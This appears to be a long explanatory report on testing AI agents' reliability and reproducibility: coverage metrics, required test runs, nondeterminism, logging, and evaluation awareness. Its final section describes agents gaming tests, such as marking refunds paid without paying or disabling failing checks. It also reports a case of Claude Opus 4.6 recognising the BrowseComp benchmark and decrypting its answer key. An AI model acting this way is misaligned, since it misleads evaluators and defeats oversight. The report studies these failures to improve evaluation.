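Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on topics. A provider can't list everything people will ask, but it can deny the assistant access to payments and let it draft emails without sending them. This limits the damage from a failure, though it does little about harmful advice. For medical questions and other high-stakes uses, the provider could declare a separate domain and test it thoroughly. It could then give a credible coverage figure for those uses, but probably not for the assistant as a whole.

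### Recording what the evidence cannot settle

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) proposes a way to keep such records. Experts first build an ontology of the subject and declare which behaviour is acceptable and under what conditions. They then break these declarations down into criteria specific enough to check against a single response. The running example is a hypothetical chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. Two of the criteria require it to ask about vaccination status when it doesn't know it and to decline questions about other diseases.

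Testers then send prompts and record a verdict of pass, fail or "cannot be determined" on each criterion. Each pass or fail needs at least one piece of evidence. In the example, someone asks whether public transport is safe, and the chatbot advises them to avoid visibly ill people and wash their hands. An epidemiologist fails the chatbot on two criteria because it didn't ask about vaccination and didn't mention that measles spreads through the air.

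Coverage is the weighted share of criteria that have received any of the three verdicts:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{a\ \text{covered}} w(a)}{\sum_{\text{all}\ a} w(a)}$$

The weight $w(a)$ reflects how serious a failure on criterion $a$ would be. The invented report for the measles chatbot gives a coverage of 62%. Of the covered criteria, the chatbot passed 71% and failed 22%, and the remaining 7% were inconclusive. Hollek and colleagues judge the chatbot unfit for release because it failed several criteria.

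Reporting coverage separately from performance is better than giving a single score, because a provider can't use a good pass rate to hide an untested 38%. The third verdict is also useful, because without it a tester who can't tell whether the agent read someone else's records might be tempted to record a pass. The record links each verdict to its prompt and response, so an auditor can recalculate the coverage.

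A provider with poor logs could still report a high coverage figure without having established much, because "cannot be determined" counts as covered. If all the criteria had equal weight, the measles tests would have produced a definite verdict on only about 58% of them.

The weights apply to coverage but not to the pass and fail rates. Suppose there are five criteria, one with a weight of 6 and four with a weight of 1 each. If a system fails only the first, the report shows full coverage and a failure rate of 20%, even though that criterion has 60% of the total weight. A regulator should ask for the weighted failure rate too.

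A single prompt can be enough to cover a criterion. Hollek and colleagues ask an expert to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and they treat the pass rate across prompts as an estimate with sampling error. But the headline pass rate is calculated across criteria and has no error margin, so a criterion the system passed once counts as much as one it passed 300 times.

A provider can also raise its coverage by declaring a narrower scope. Hollek and colleagues accept that coverage figures for different scopes aren't comparable, and they want formal audits to be done by a separate organisation from the one whose system is tested. The method is still a proposal, illustrated with invented results, and an ontology contains only what its experts thought to include. Once a system is in use, a Good–Turing estimate from its logs would be a good check on the experts' list. 90% coverage of the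 list is much less reassuring if 15% of requests fit none of the list's categories.

### Limiting use to what testers examined

A regulator could go further and permit only the uses that the provider has tested. The permission would match the evidence, and the provider would have a reason to test more, because it could sell each additional use it tested. The rule would also place the burden of unknown risks on the company that profits from the product instead of on its first users.

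The usual objection is that users will go beyond the permitted uses anyway. Few people read the conditions, and someone with a cough will ask the measles chatbot about pneumonia. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so stating the limits in the instructions would not be enough for them. A strict rule also has drawbacks, since an untested answer may be better than none, and people whom one product turns away may go to another that nobody has tested.

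These objections are strong if the restriction exists only on paper, but weaker if software enforces it and the provider has tested how well it holds. Hollek and colleagues exclude out-of-scope questions from the coverage figure but count tests of whether the chatbot declines them, and the refund provider could do the same. Suppose 10% of its 20,000 monthly requests concern something other than refunds, and the agent wrongly acts on 5% of those. The agent would then take 100 actions a month that the tests don't cover. A regulator who knows both percentages can decide whether the restriction is good enough. If the logs show that many of these customers want the same thing, such as a change of delivery address, the company should either test that use and permit it or remove the agent's ability to edit addresses.

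## How many test runs a claim about failures needs

Testers can only estimate percentages like these from a limited number of runs, and the rarer the failure, the more runs they need. A short formula gives the minimum number of runs needed to support the refund provider's claim of fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000 requests.

Suppose the agent pays the wrong person with probability $p$ on each request, independently of the others. It then gets through $n$ requests without a wrong payment with probability $(1-p)^n$. The regulator wants this probability to be small whenever the claim is false. The usual limit is 5%:

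$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 runs without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000 it gives 29,956. Dividing 3 by the rate gives approximately the same number.

The clean test supports the claim with 95% confidence, which means that an agent at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the agent is 95% likely to be below the limit, because that also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. The limit is also not especially strict, since an agent right at 1 in 1,000 still makes 20 wrong payments a month.

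A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that misdirects 1 payment in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The provider could instead allow one failure in about 4,740 runs, but it has to decide this beforehand. It also has to report every attempt, because an agent at the limit passes 5% of the time, and a provider that keeps repeating the whole test has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

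Measuring the failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. Testers need to see about 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, according to *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report on automated vehicles for the research organisation RAND. At 1 wrong payment in 1,000, that takes about 96,000 requests, or nearly five months of the refund agent's work.

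These figures assume that the test requests resemble real ones and that the graders notice every wrong payment. If the graders miss one in five wrong payments, the number of runs needed rises from 2,995 to 3,744.

### Repeated runs of the same case

A provider with only 300 test cases might run each one 10 times and report 3,000 runs without a failure. But runs of the same case aren't independent. Whether the agent pays the right customer or confuses the father and daughter who share a surname and postcode, it will probably do the same thing in most of the 10 runs, so the other nine add little evidence.

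Statisticians who work with surveys have a standard correction for this. If testers run each case $m$ times, and the correlation between two runs of the same case is $\rho$, then $n$ runs in total carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. The correlation is 0 if one run reveals nothing about the next and 1 if a case always gives the same result. With 3,000 runs, 10 per case and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5 and the test is worth about 545 independent runs. If none of them fails, the provider can claim a rate below roughly 5.5 in 1,000, which could mean 110 wrong payments a month. (The correction strictly concerns the precision of an average, so it is only approximate for a test without failures.)

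Running the same cases more often hardly helps. With 100 runs for each of the 300 cases, the 30,000 runs would provide only as much information as 594 independent runs, and more repeats could never raise that number above 600. Running 3,000 different cases once each would count as 3,000 independent runs.

Testers can't measure the correlation if nothing fails. They could use the correlation from an earlier version that did fail, but a cautious regulator would count each case only once. Then 300 cases without a failure would support a claim of about 1 failure in 100.

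Researchers understand fairly well why failures cluster. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers programs that separate teams write for the same job. If one program fails on some input, that input is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Repeated runs of one agent on the same input also share a model and instructions, so their failures should cluster at least as much.

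### What an average hides

Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has the same expected success rate as one that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Running each task several times would reveal the difference.

| | 90% chance on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
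| Succeeds at least once in eight runs | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Succeeds in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 0.64 | 1 |

If eight customers send the same request, the first agent has only a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of treating them all correctly. Researchers call the second row pass@8 and the third pass^8. A provider that reports only pass@8 makes the first agent look almost perfect, but that figure matters only if someone can pick out a correct attempt from the eight.

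The last row uses the consistency formula from Rabanser and colleagues. Their five runs per task are enough to reveal large inconsistencies, but the resulting score tends to be somewhat too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0 in the long run but 0.2 on average over five runs. Five runs will also usually miss rare failures. If the agent misdirects a particular payment once in 100 runs, it has a 95% chance of looking perfectly consistent in five.

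### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in that study. Three others cover whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Three more are the robustness ratios for rewording, altered data formats and failing tools.

Another three measures deal with the agent's confidence, which Rabanser and colleagues obtained by asking it to rate itself after each task. The first is calibration. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings still don't help anyone decide which refunds to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a successful task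 has a higher rating than a failed one when the two are compared. The third measure, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination.

The last two measures are about safety, namely how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

The 15 models mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of computing resources also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse, which is discouraging for a company that hopes to send only the doubtful cases to a person. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity.

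The overall reliability score leaves out safety because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. This is sensible, but the separate safety score has a similar problem. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, so an agent with a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a minor one in 4%. A regulator should therefore ask for the violation rate and the average severity separately.

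Even if a model had broken no rule on any of the 26 airline tasks, and the regulator counted each task once, the result would only support a claim that the violation rate is below about 11%. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that more autonomous systems should have to be more reliable, since a person who reviews an assistant's work can catch errors that an unattended agent would carry out.

### From a demonstration to daily use

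In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested how many systems that do well in a demonstration would also meet a stricter standard. The experiment covered six kinds of document work in financial firms, such as extracting the terms of a fund or screening names against a list. Four models did this work in three configurations. In the first, the model received plain instructions. In the second, it also had to cite sources and state its confidence, and in the third, it also checked its own output. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations three times.

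To pass as a demonstration, a combination had to get everything right in one run on one case. To pass for production, it had to meet up to four criteria:

- Accuracy: at least 99% of the individual items in its output, such as a fee or a date, are correct across all cases and runs.
- Reproducibility: the same input gives the same output every time.
- Groundedness: at least 95% of the passages it cites really occur in the source.
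- Detectability: its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Fifty-seven combinations passed the demonstration, and 32 of those passed for production. Of the other 25, 22 failed on accuracy, two of them on accuracy alone, and three failed only on reproducibility. Ahuja points out that reproducibility was the sole cause more often than accuracy, but a difference of one combination is too small to support much of a conclusion.

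The averages also hid weak spots. One model got 93% of items right overall but only 32% when reconciling account balances with lists of transactions. It did about as well as chance at judging whether the balances matched, and it usually got the amount of any discrepancy wrong. A demonstration limited to the yes-or-no question could easily have gone well.

Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors at or below 1%. With the plain configuration, a reviewer would have to check everything, because its output included no confidence ratings to show which items to check. Adding confidence ratings and source citations reduced the share to 49%. Adding a self-check as well reduced it to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain configuration. On new cases, the remaining errors exceeded 1% in three of 20 combinations with citations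 and in four of 20 with the self-check. The paper presents the self-check configuration as the only one that misses the target, which seems harsh when the two differ by only one combination.

The paper acknowledges that the thresholds are one practitioner's opinion, and four of the six kinds of work used invented documents that were cleaner than real ones. The samples are also small for a 99% standard. The 5,093 scored items come to about 71 per combination, so a single error puts a combination below 99%, and one whose true accuracy was exactly 99% would pass only about half the time. A combination with no errors in 71 items has shown an error rate below about 4%, but only if the items are independent, and items from the same document are not. An item that comes out differently in one run out of ten also has a 73% chance of matching in all three runs. The test is good at rejecting bad systems,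 but passing it falls well short of establishing 99% accuracy.

### Failures too rare to test for

Testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is extremely low, because failures take too long to appear. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. Such strict targets are reasonable for large fleets. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

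Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 time units, and this took nearly 12 times as much testing. They also see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the system for a long time without failure. If the refund provider finds a wrong payment at run 1,800, changes the agent's instructions and carries on to run 2,995, it hasn't completed a clean test of either version of the agent.

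Showing that backup programs rarely fail together would take as much testing as showing that a single program is equally reliable. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every action, once a second, and each fails once in a million actions. Butler and Finelli put the chance of two failing together during an hour at about 1 in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't. In an experiment they cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs each, and failures coincided much more often than they would have if they were independent. A refund company that adds a second language model to check the first should therefore test the pair together instead of multiplying their failure rates.

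Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are no worse, testers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to test for those, but the vehicles won't perform that perfectly.

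Jones (2025) objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the 400-year figure depends on the size of the fleet. A hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size is presumably already in public use, so it can't supply the evidence for deciding whether to allow that use.

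The claim about the refund agent is much easier to test, because it concerns a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a provider can run thousands of simulated requests at once. Butler and Finelli note that if a system receives one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, testing even the aircraft target would take 1.3 years instead of a million. They add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs three minutes to establish who should have received each refund, checking 2,995 runs takes about 150 hours, and checking 29,956 takes about 1,500.

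### What earlier evidence can add

The formulas so far assume that nobody knew anything about the system before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no knowledge, and then sees a system run for some time without failure, should give it only an even chance of running that long again. After handling 2,995 requests without error, the refund company's system would have an even chance of making a wrong payment in the next 2,995, which is under five days' work.

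Developers usually do know something beforehand. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini agrees with RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven, but says that nobody would build a vehicle without many precautions that support some confidence in its safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much testing this confidence can save. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate already meets a goal $\epsilon$, which is stricter than the claimed limit $p$. The method then assumes the least favourable situation that fits this belief. For a test without failures, that means the rate is exactly $\epsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and otherwise only just above $p$, where it is hardest to detect. After $n$ clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is at least

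$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the refund provider can justify 90% confidence, before testing, that its agent misdirects at most 1 payment in 10,000. It needs 830 clean runs to reach 95% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim. If it can justify only 10% confidence before testing, it needs 5,710 runs, nearly twice the 2,995 from the simple formula. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues find that 90% prior confidence that a design is 100 times safer than human drivers reduces the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% raises it to 476 million.

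The argument therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. A good record with earlier products provides only limited support. Assuming no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds, after $n$ successes out of $n$, at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. To reach 90%, the provider would need to know that eight earlier agents had all met the 1-in-10,000 goal. The new agent would also have to be similar to them, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. Expert analysis deserves some suspicion too. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong".

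Design is probably a better source of confidence. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a simple safety mechanism, separate from the trained model, that engineers can verify by conventional means. For the refund agent, the payment tool could require that the order belong to the person who has logged in. Only allowing refunds to the original card would be weaker, because an agent that opened the father's order by mistake would still pay the father. If the first rule works, the wrong-payment rate depends mostly on a few lines of ordinary code and a login check, whatever the language model does.

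The choice of statistical method can also make the results too optimistic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that one standard starting assumption in analyzing test driving puts extra weight on failure rates near zero. The method of Zhao and colleagues avoids this by using only the belief that the assessor states, but it can require far more driving when failures occur. In their example with 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under RAND's approach. It also never supports a claim stricter than the original goal, no matter how many miles are driven without a failure.

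Updates cancel much of the saving. Suppose a developer releases a new version after the vehicle has driven the 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and with 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the first version needed, because that version started with 90% confidence that it met a demanding goal, while the new one is only compared with the first. The refund provider would find it hard to justify 99% confidence after replacing the agent's language model, because models differ so much in consistency. It could keep the old runs as evidence about the payment tool's rule if that rule hasn't changed, but it should count the new model's runs from zero.

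## Whether a result can be reproduced

A regulator who doubts the refund provider's 2,995 clean runs could ask someone to repeat them. The regulator may want to know whether the agent gives the same answer to the same request today, whether the company can recreate a decision from six months ago, or whether another laboratory would reach the same conclusion. A system can do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others.

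Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, defines several measures of reproducibility for banks that let AI agents decide on loans. Current outcome reproducibility is the share of repeated runs that give the system's most common answer, averaged over all cases. Historical outcome reproducibility is the share of cases where today's system gives the originally recorded answer. Process reproducibility also requires the steps that mattered to match, and exact trace reproducibility requires every word of the record to match. In one test with ten agents working in a chain, the records differed between runs in all 32 cases, while the final decision differed in 25.

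A company can lose the ability to recreate a decision even if its system involves no randomness. Han fitted an ordinary statistical credit model to 5,808 past applications, then fitted a new version to 7,745. On 1,937 other applications, the two versions were almost equally good at ranking applicants, and each repeated its own scores exactly, but they gave different decisions on 23. The old version scored one of these 0.5580, above the 0.55 threshold for denial, while the new version scored it 0.5488, which meant referral to a person. A bank that kept only the new version couldn't reproduce the denial, and any reasons it drew from that version would explain a referral instead.

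Han also ran 32 invented financial cases on four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The first two releases gave the same most common answer in every case, but agreement with the first release then fell to 29 of 32. Every changed answer was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it, and the new answers may have been better. The cases that changed in the third release weren't the same as those that changed in the fourth, so an auditor couldn't tell from the number of matching answers which old decisions to check.

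Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two ways another laboratory can reproduce a result. Results reproducibility means getting statistically similar numbers from a reimplemented method, while inferential reproducibility means reaching similar conclusions with a different set-up. A regulator usually needs inferential reproducibility, because a claim about the refund agent shouldn't depend on one laboratory's simulator. Han's experiments show how it can fail. At temperature zero, the same model made perfectly repeatable decisions both as a single agent and as a chain of ten, but the two set-ups agreed on only 16 of 32 cases.

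### A perfect score for a default answer

Current outcome reproducibility is calculated as

$$R = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{runs of case } c \text{ that give its most common answer}}{\text{all runs of case } c}$$

where $C$ is the number of cases. Like the consistency score from Rabanser and colleagues, this formula ignores whether an answer is right. It also ignores the answers to other cases, so a refund agent that refused every request would score 1. It would also satisfy the provider's claim, since it would never pay the wrong person.

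Han tested a small language model, llama3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on 32 real credit applications. The older credit model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. The language model processed each application five times at temperature zero and approved all 32 every time. Its records were identical to the last character, so it scored perfectly on both outcome and trace.

Lower scores can also be misleading. With the temperature left unset, a chain of 50 agents using the same model scored 0.74, even though denial was its most common decision on 30 of the 32 applications. A chain of ten scored 0.62. Picking at random among the three possible decisions would average about 0.56 over five runs, so 0.62 is little better than chance.

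Han therefore adds a measure of how widely the decisions are spread. It is 0 if every case gets the same answer, as with the system that approved everyone, and 1 if the cases are divided evenly among the possible answers. A low score is a useful warning, but the measure doesn't assess quality, since a system that sorted applicants by their initials could score close to 1. To catch a default answer, testers need cases whose right answers differ. Han's samples are small, and the older credit model's decisions don't prove who deserved credit, but the formula would have the same flaw with any model.

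### Why the same request gets different answers

Besides setting the temperature to zero, testers can fix the "seed", the number that starts the random sequence, so that the same random word choices recur. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed has no effect on variation from differences in arithmetic or in the server.

Those differences can be large. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

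Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

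Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to parallel threads finishing at different times. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this common explanation for the calculations that produce answers. The same group of requests gives the same result every time, but the group depends on who else is using the server, which customers can't control. Engineers can prevent this variation by writing software that adds in the same order whatever the size of the group. With such software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

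Making a model's output exactly repeatable slows it down. A test workload took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% with its own serving software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is an engineering problem that can be solved. That seems right for a company that runs its own model, but a company that rents one depends on its host to offer exact repetition. A laboratory with different chips may still get different answers.

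Hardware can change scores as well as wording. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the maths exam AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so the best and worst combinations were at least 17 points apart. The exam has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers make a big difference. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all the variation.

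Hosts may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted services that all offered the open model gpt-oss-120B. On average, the six compressed versions scored 5.5 points lower than the 13 full-precision ones on one maths benchmark and 9 points lower on another. Quick general-knowledge tests showed no gap. Comparing word probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts also separated the two groups. A regulator could use such a comparison to check whether a host still serves the version that testers examined. However, the compressed services carried labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8", so the study doesn't show how well the method catches a host that conceals the change.

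*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for comparing chatbots, notes that some hosts may serve compressed models without saying so. The platform also can't verify whether a closed model's answer comes from the model alone or from extra processing around it. Serving software can also affect results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on the maths benchmark GSM8K when run with Ollama, a popular program, than with the study's reference software.

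Automated graders are often language models, so they vary for the same reasons. Suppose the refund agent makes 10 wrong payments in 10,000, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct payments. The test will report about 60 failures. If an update cuts the grader's false alarm rate to 0.2%, the next test will report about 30, even though the agent hasn't changed.

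Tools and websites change too. An agent that checks a courier's tracking page may rightly refuse a refund on Monday and grant it on Tuesday. Finally, a provider can update a model, retire it or remove a setting. When Han tried to set the temperature to zero for Claude Opus 5, the request failed because Anthropic had withdrawn the setting. An older hosted model, fixed to a dated release and set to temperature zero, gave a different decision in 1 of 320 runs. Han treats this as a counterexample, with too little evidence to estimate a rate, and doesn't claim that the provider had secretly changed the release.

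### What to keep for a rerun

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs because summary scores aren't enough to interpret or repeat a test. Canada's department for innovation and industry gives similar advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Between them, they recommend recording:

- the exact model version and the company that hosted it;
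- the settings, including temperature, reasoning effort, the number of runs per case and whether safeguards were on;
- all prompts, including the system's standing instructions;
- the version of the test, when its authors wrote the questions, and any right answers that change over time;
- the test code, identified by its commit hash (a label for one exact state of the software);
- everything that went into and came out of the model, including its exchanges with tools;
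- the grader's model version, prompt and logs, or the instructions to human graders;
- the purpose of each run, such as debugging, tuning or the final test.

The last item helps a regulator check that the provider didn't run the final test several times and submit the best result. Han also proposes that companies keep the model, the decision thresholds and whatever one agent passed to the next. If a host won't release its model, the company can run a model of its own or give the agent less authority.

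A good record is useful even when nobody can rerun the test. An auditor who reads the log of a misdirected refund can see which account the agent opened and what the database returned. A rerun can't establish that, since the agent may act differently the second time. But the auditor needs reruns to find out how often the mistake recurs, or whether the agent would have paid correctly if the postcode had been different. Testers can also apply a new grader to old logs. Since the agent's actions are the same, any change in the number of failures comes from the grader.

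Han gives a lower limit on how much a company must record:

$$H(B) \ge H(T \mid Y)$$

$H(B)$ is the amount of information in the records, and $H(T \mid Y)$ is the auditor's remaining uncertainty about the process after learning the decision. If the agent could have reached a refusal by eight equally likely routes, the records must contain at least 3 bits to tell them apart. Meeting this minimum isn't sufficient, since a company could store gigabytes of logs that don't identify the route.

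### Frozen and live tests

Customers and websites change, so even complete records don't let testers repeat a live test exactly. To make a test repeatable, testers have to keep fixed copies of the requests, the database and the tools' responses. They can then give every version of the refund agent the same test. But a fixed test becomes less realistic as it ages. After a year, it may lack a payment method that many customers now use, and its questions may have leaked into training data. A live test avoids the first problem and largely avoids the second, but if the failure rate rises between two live tests, it isn't clear whether the agent or its surroundings changed.

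The Network lists comparability and resemblance to real use as separate aims and lets the balance between them depend on the test's purpose. It also recommends turning off internet access where it isn't essential, partly because models may search for the answers. This is sensible for exam-style tests, but for an agent whose job is to read websites, it would remove much of what the test is meant to measure.

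Suppose the refund provider runs both kinds of test, and in March the agent misdirects 2 payments per 1,000 in the frozen test and 3 in the live one. If the September figures are 2 and 6, and both tests are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, the customers or tools have probably changed. If both figures have risen, the provider should first suspect the agent. A steady frozen result doesn't rule out a fault in the agent, because an update could have made it worse only at requests that the frozen test lacks.

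Testers can also record the tools' responses during a live test and replay them later, but they need a simulator again when a new version of the agent opens an order that the old version never opened.

Frozen tests eventually need new cases. When testers replace some of the cases, they should run the old version of the agent on both the old and the new ones. Otherwise, if the score drops, they can't tell whether the test got harder or the agent got worse. If the agent runs on a hosted model, they have to do this before the provider retires that model.

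### When similar results are enough

Laboratories can reproduce a failure rate without getting identical outputs. Suppose two laboratories each test the agent on 10,000 different requests, and one finds 12 wrong payments while the other finds 18. If the true rate were the same in both, a gap at least this large would occur about 36% of the time, so the results are compatible. If the counts were 12 and 30, the chance would be under 1%, and the laboratories should look for a difference in their methods.

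Small tests can miss a real difference between laboratories. If each laboratory tried only 300 requests, and one found no wrong payments while the other found three, the difference could be due to chance, even though three in 300 is ten times the claimed limit. The laboratories should decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept, then run enough cases to rule out a larger one. In an example from ISED, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually give a more precise answer.

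Similar totals can also hide different individual decisions. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, changing the serving software often altered more individual answers than the difference in accuracy suggested. Laboratories that use the same cases should therefore report the share of cases on which they disagree. A person who was refused credit needs the bank to reconstruct that decision, not just reproduce the overall refusal rate.

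Exact repetition can mislead testers about how a system behaves in use, because software that always repeats its answers may hide variation that customers of the ordinary service would see. Yuan and colleagues recommend measuring typical performance by random sampling with several runs, reported with error bars. They reserve high-precision arithmetic for tests that rely on a single run at temperature zero. The refund provider could use exact repetition to trace a particular fault and repeated runs on the ordinary service to estimate how often faults occur.

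### Test material that evaluators can't publish

Another laboratory can repeat a test only if it can get the test material. ISED favours openness by default but would withhold questions about weapons, methods for defeating safeguards, and test sets that developers could train on. It suggests giving the public a general description, giving trusted bodies such as governments more sensitive details, and giving the developer whatever it needs to fix the faults. Where the questions must stay secret, evaluators can still explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps publish invented examples. A laboratory with only this information can build a similar test and see whether it reaches the same conclusion, but it can't check the original score.

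ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to limit leaks into training data, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training questions. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the two parts to see whether it has trained on the public one. ISED suggests that impartial third parties hold the secret part and run the tests.

Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. Faulty questions are likely to stay in a test longer when few people can read them, and the logs needed to find a grading error may contain the same secret questions. Sending a question to a hosted model discloses it to the host, so evaluators need an agreement that the host won't keep the questions or use them for training.

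## Systems that behave differently when tested

If the refund agent treats test requests differently from customers' requests, two laboratories can reproduce the same failure rate and both be wrong about real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, can cause this. The agent might recognise an invented customer and check the account twice, though it checks a real customer's account only once. Test gaming, which means scoring well without doing the intended task, also makes test results a poor guide to real use. For example, if the grader counts a refund as paid when the order's status reads "refunded", the agent could pass by editing that field without sending the customer any money.

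A model can game a test without recognising it as one. For example, a coding agent that switches off a failing check in a test may do the same in a customer's project. A model can also recognise a test and still do the task honestly. Sometimes, though, awareness leads to gaming. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case from earlier work involving BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 web research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key, and it made 16 further attempts.

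### Why more runs don't help

A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If the agent recognises a share $a$ of the test requests, its expected failure rate in the test is

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

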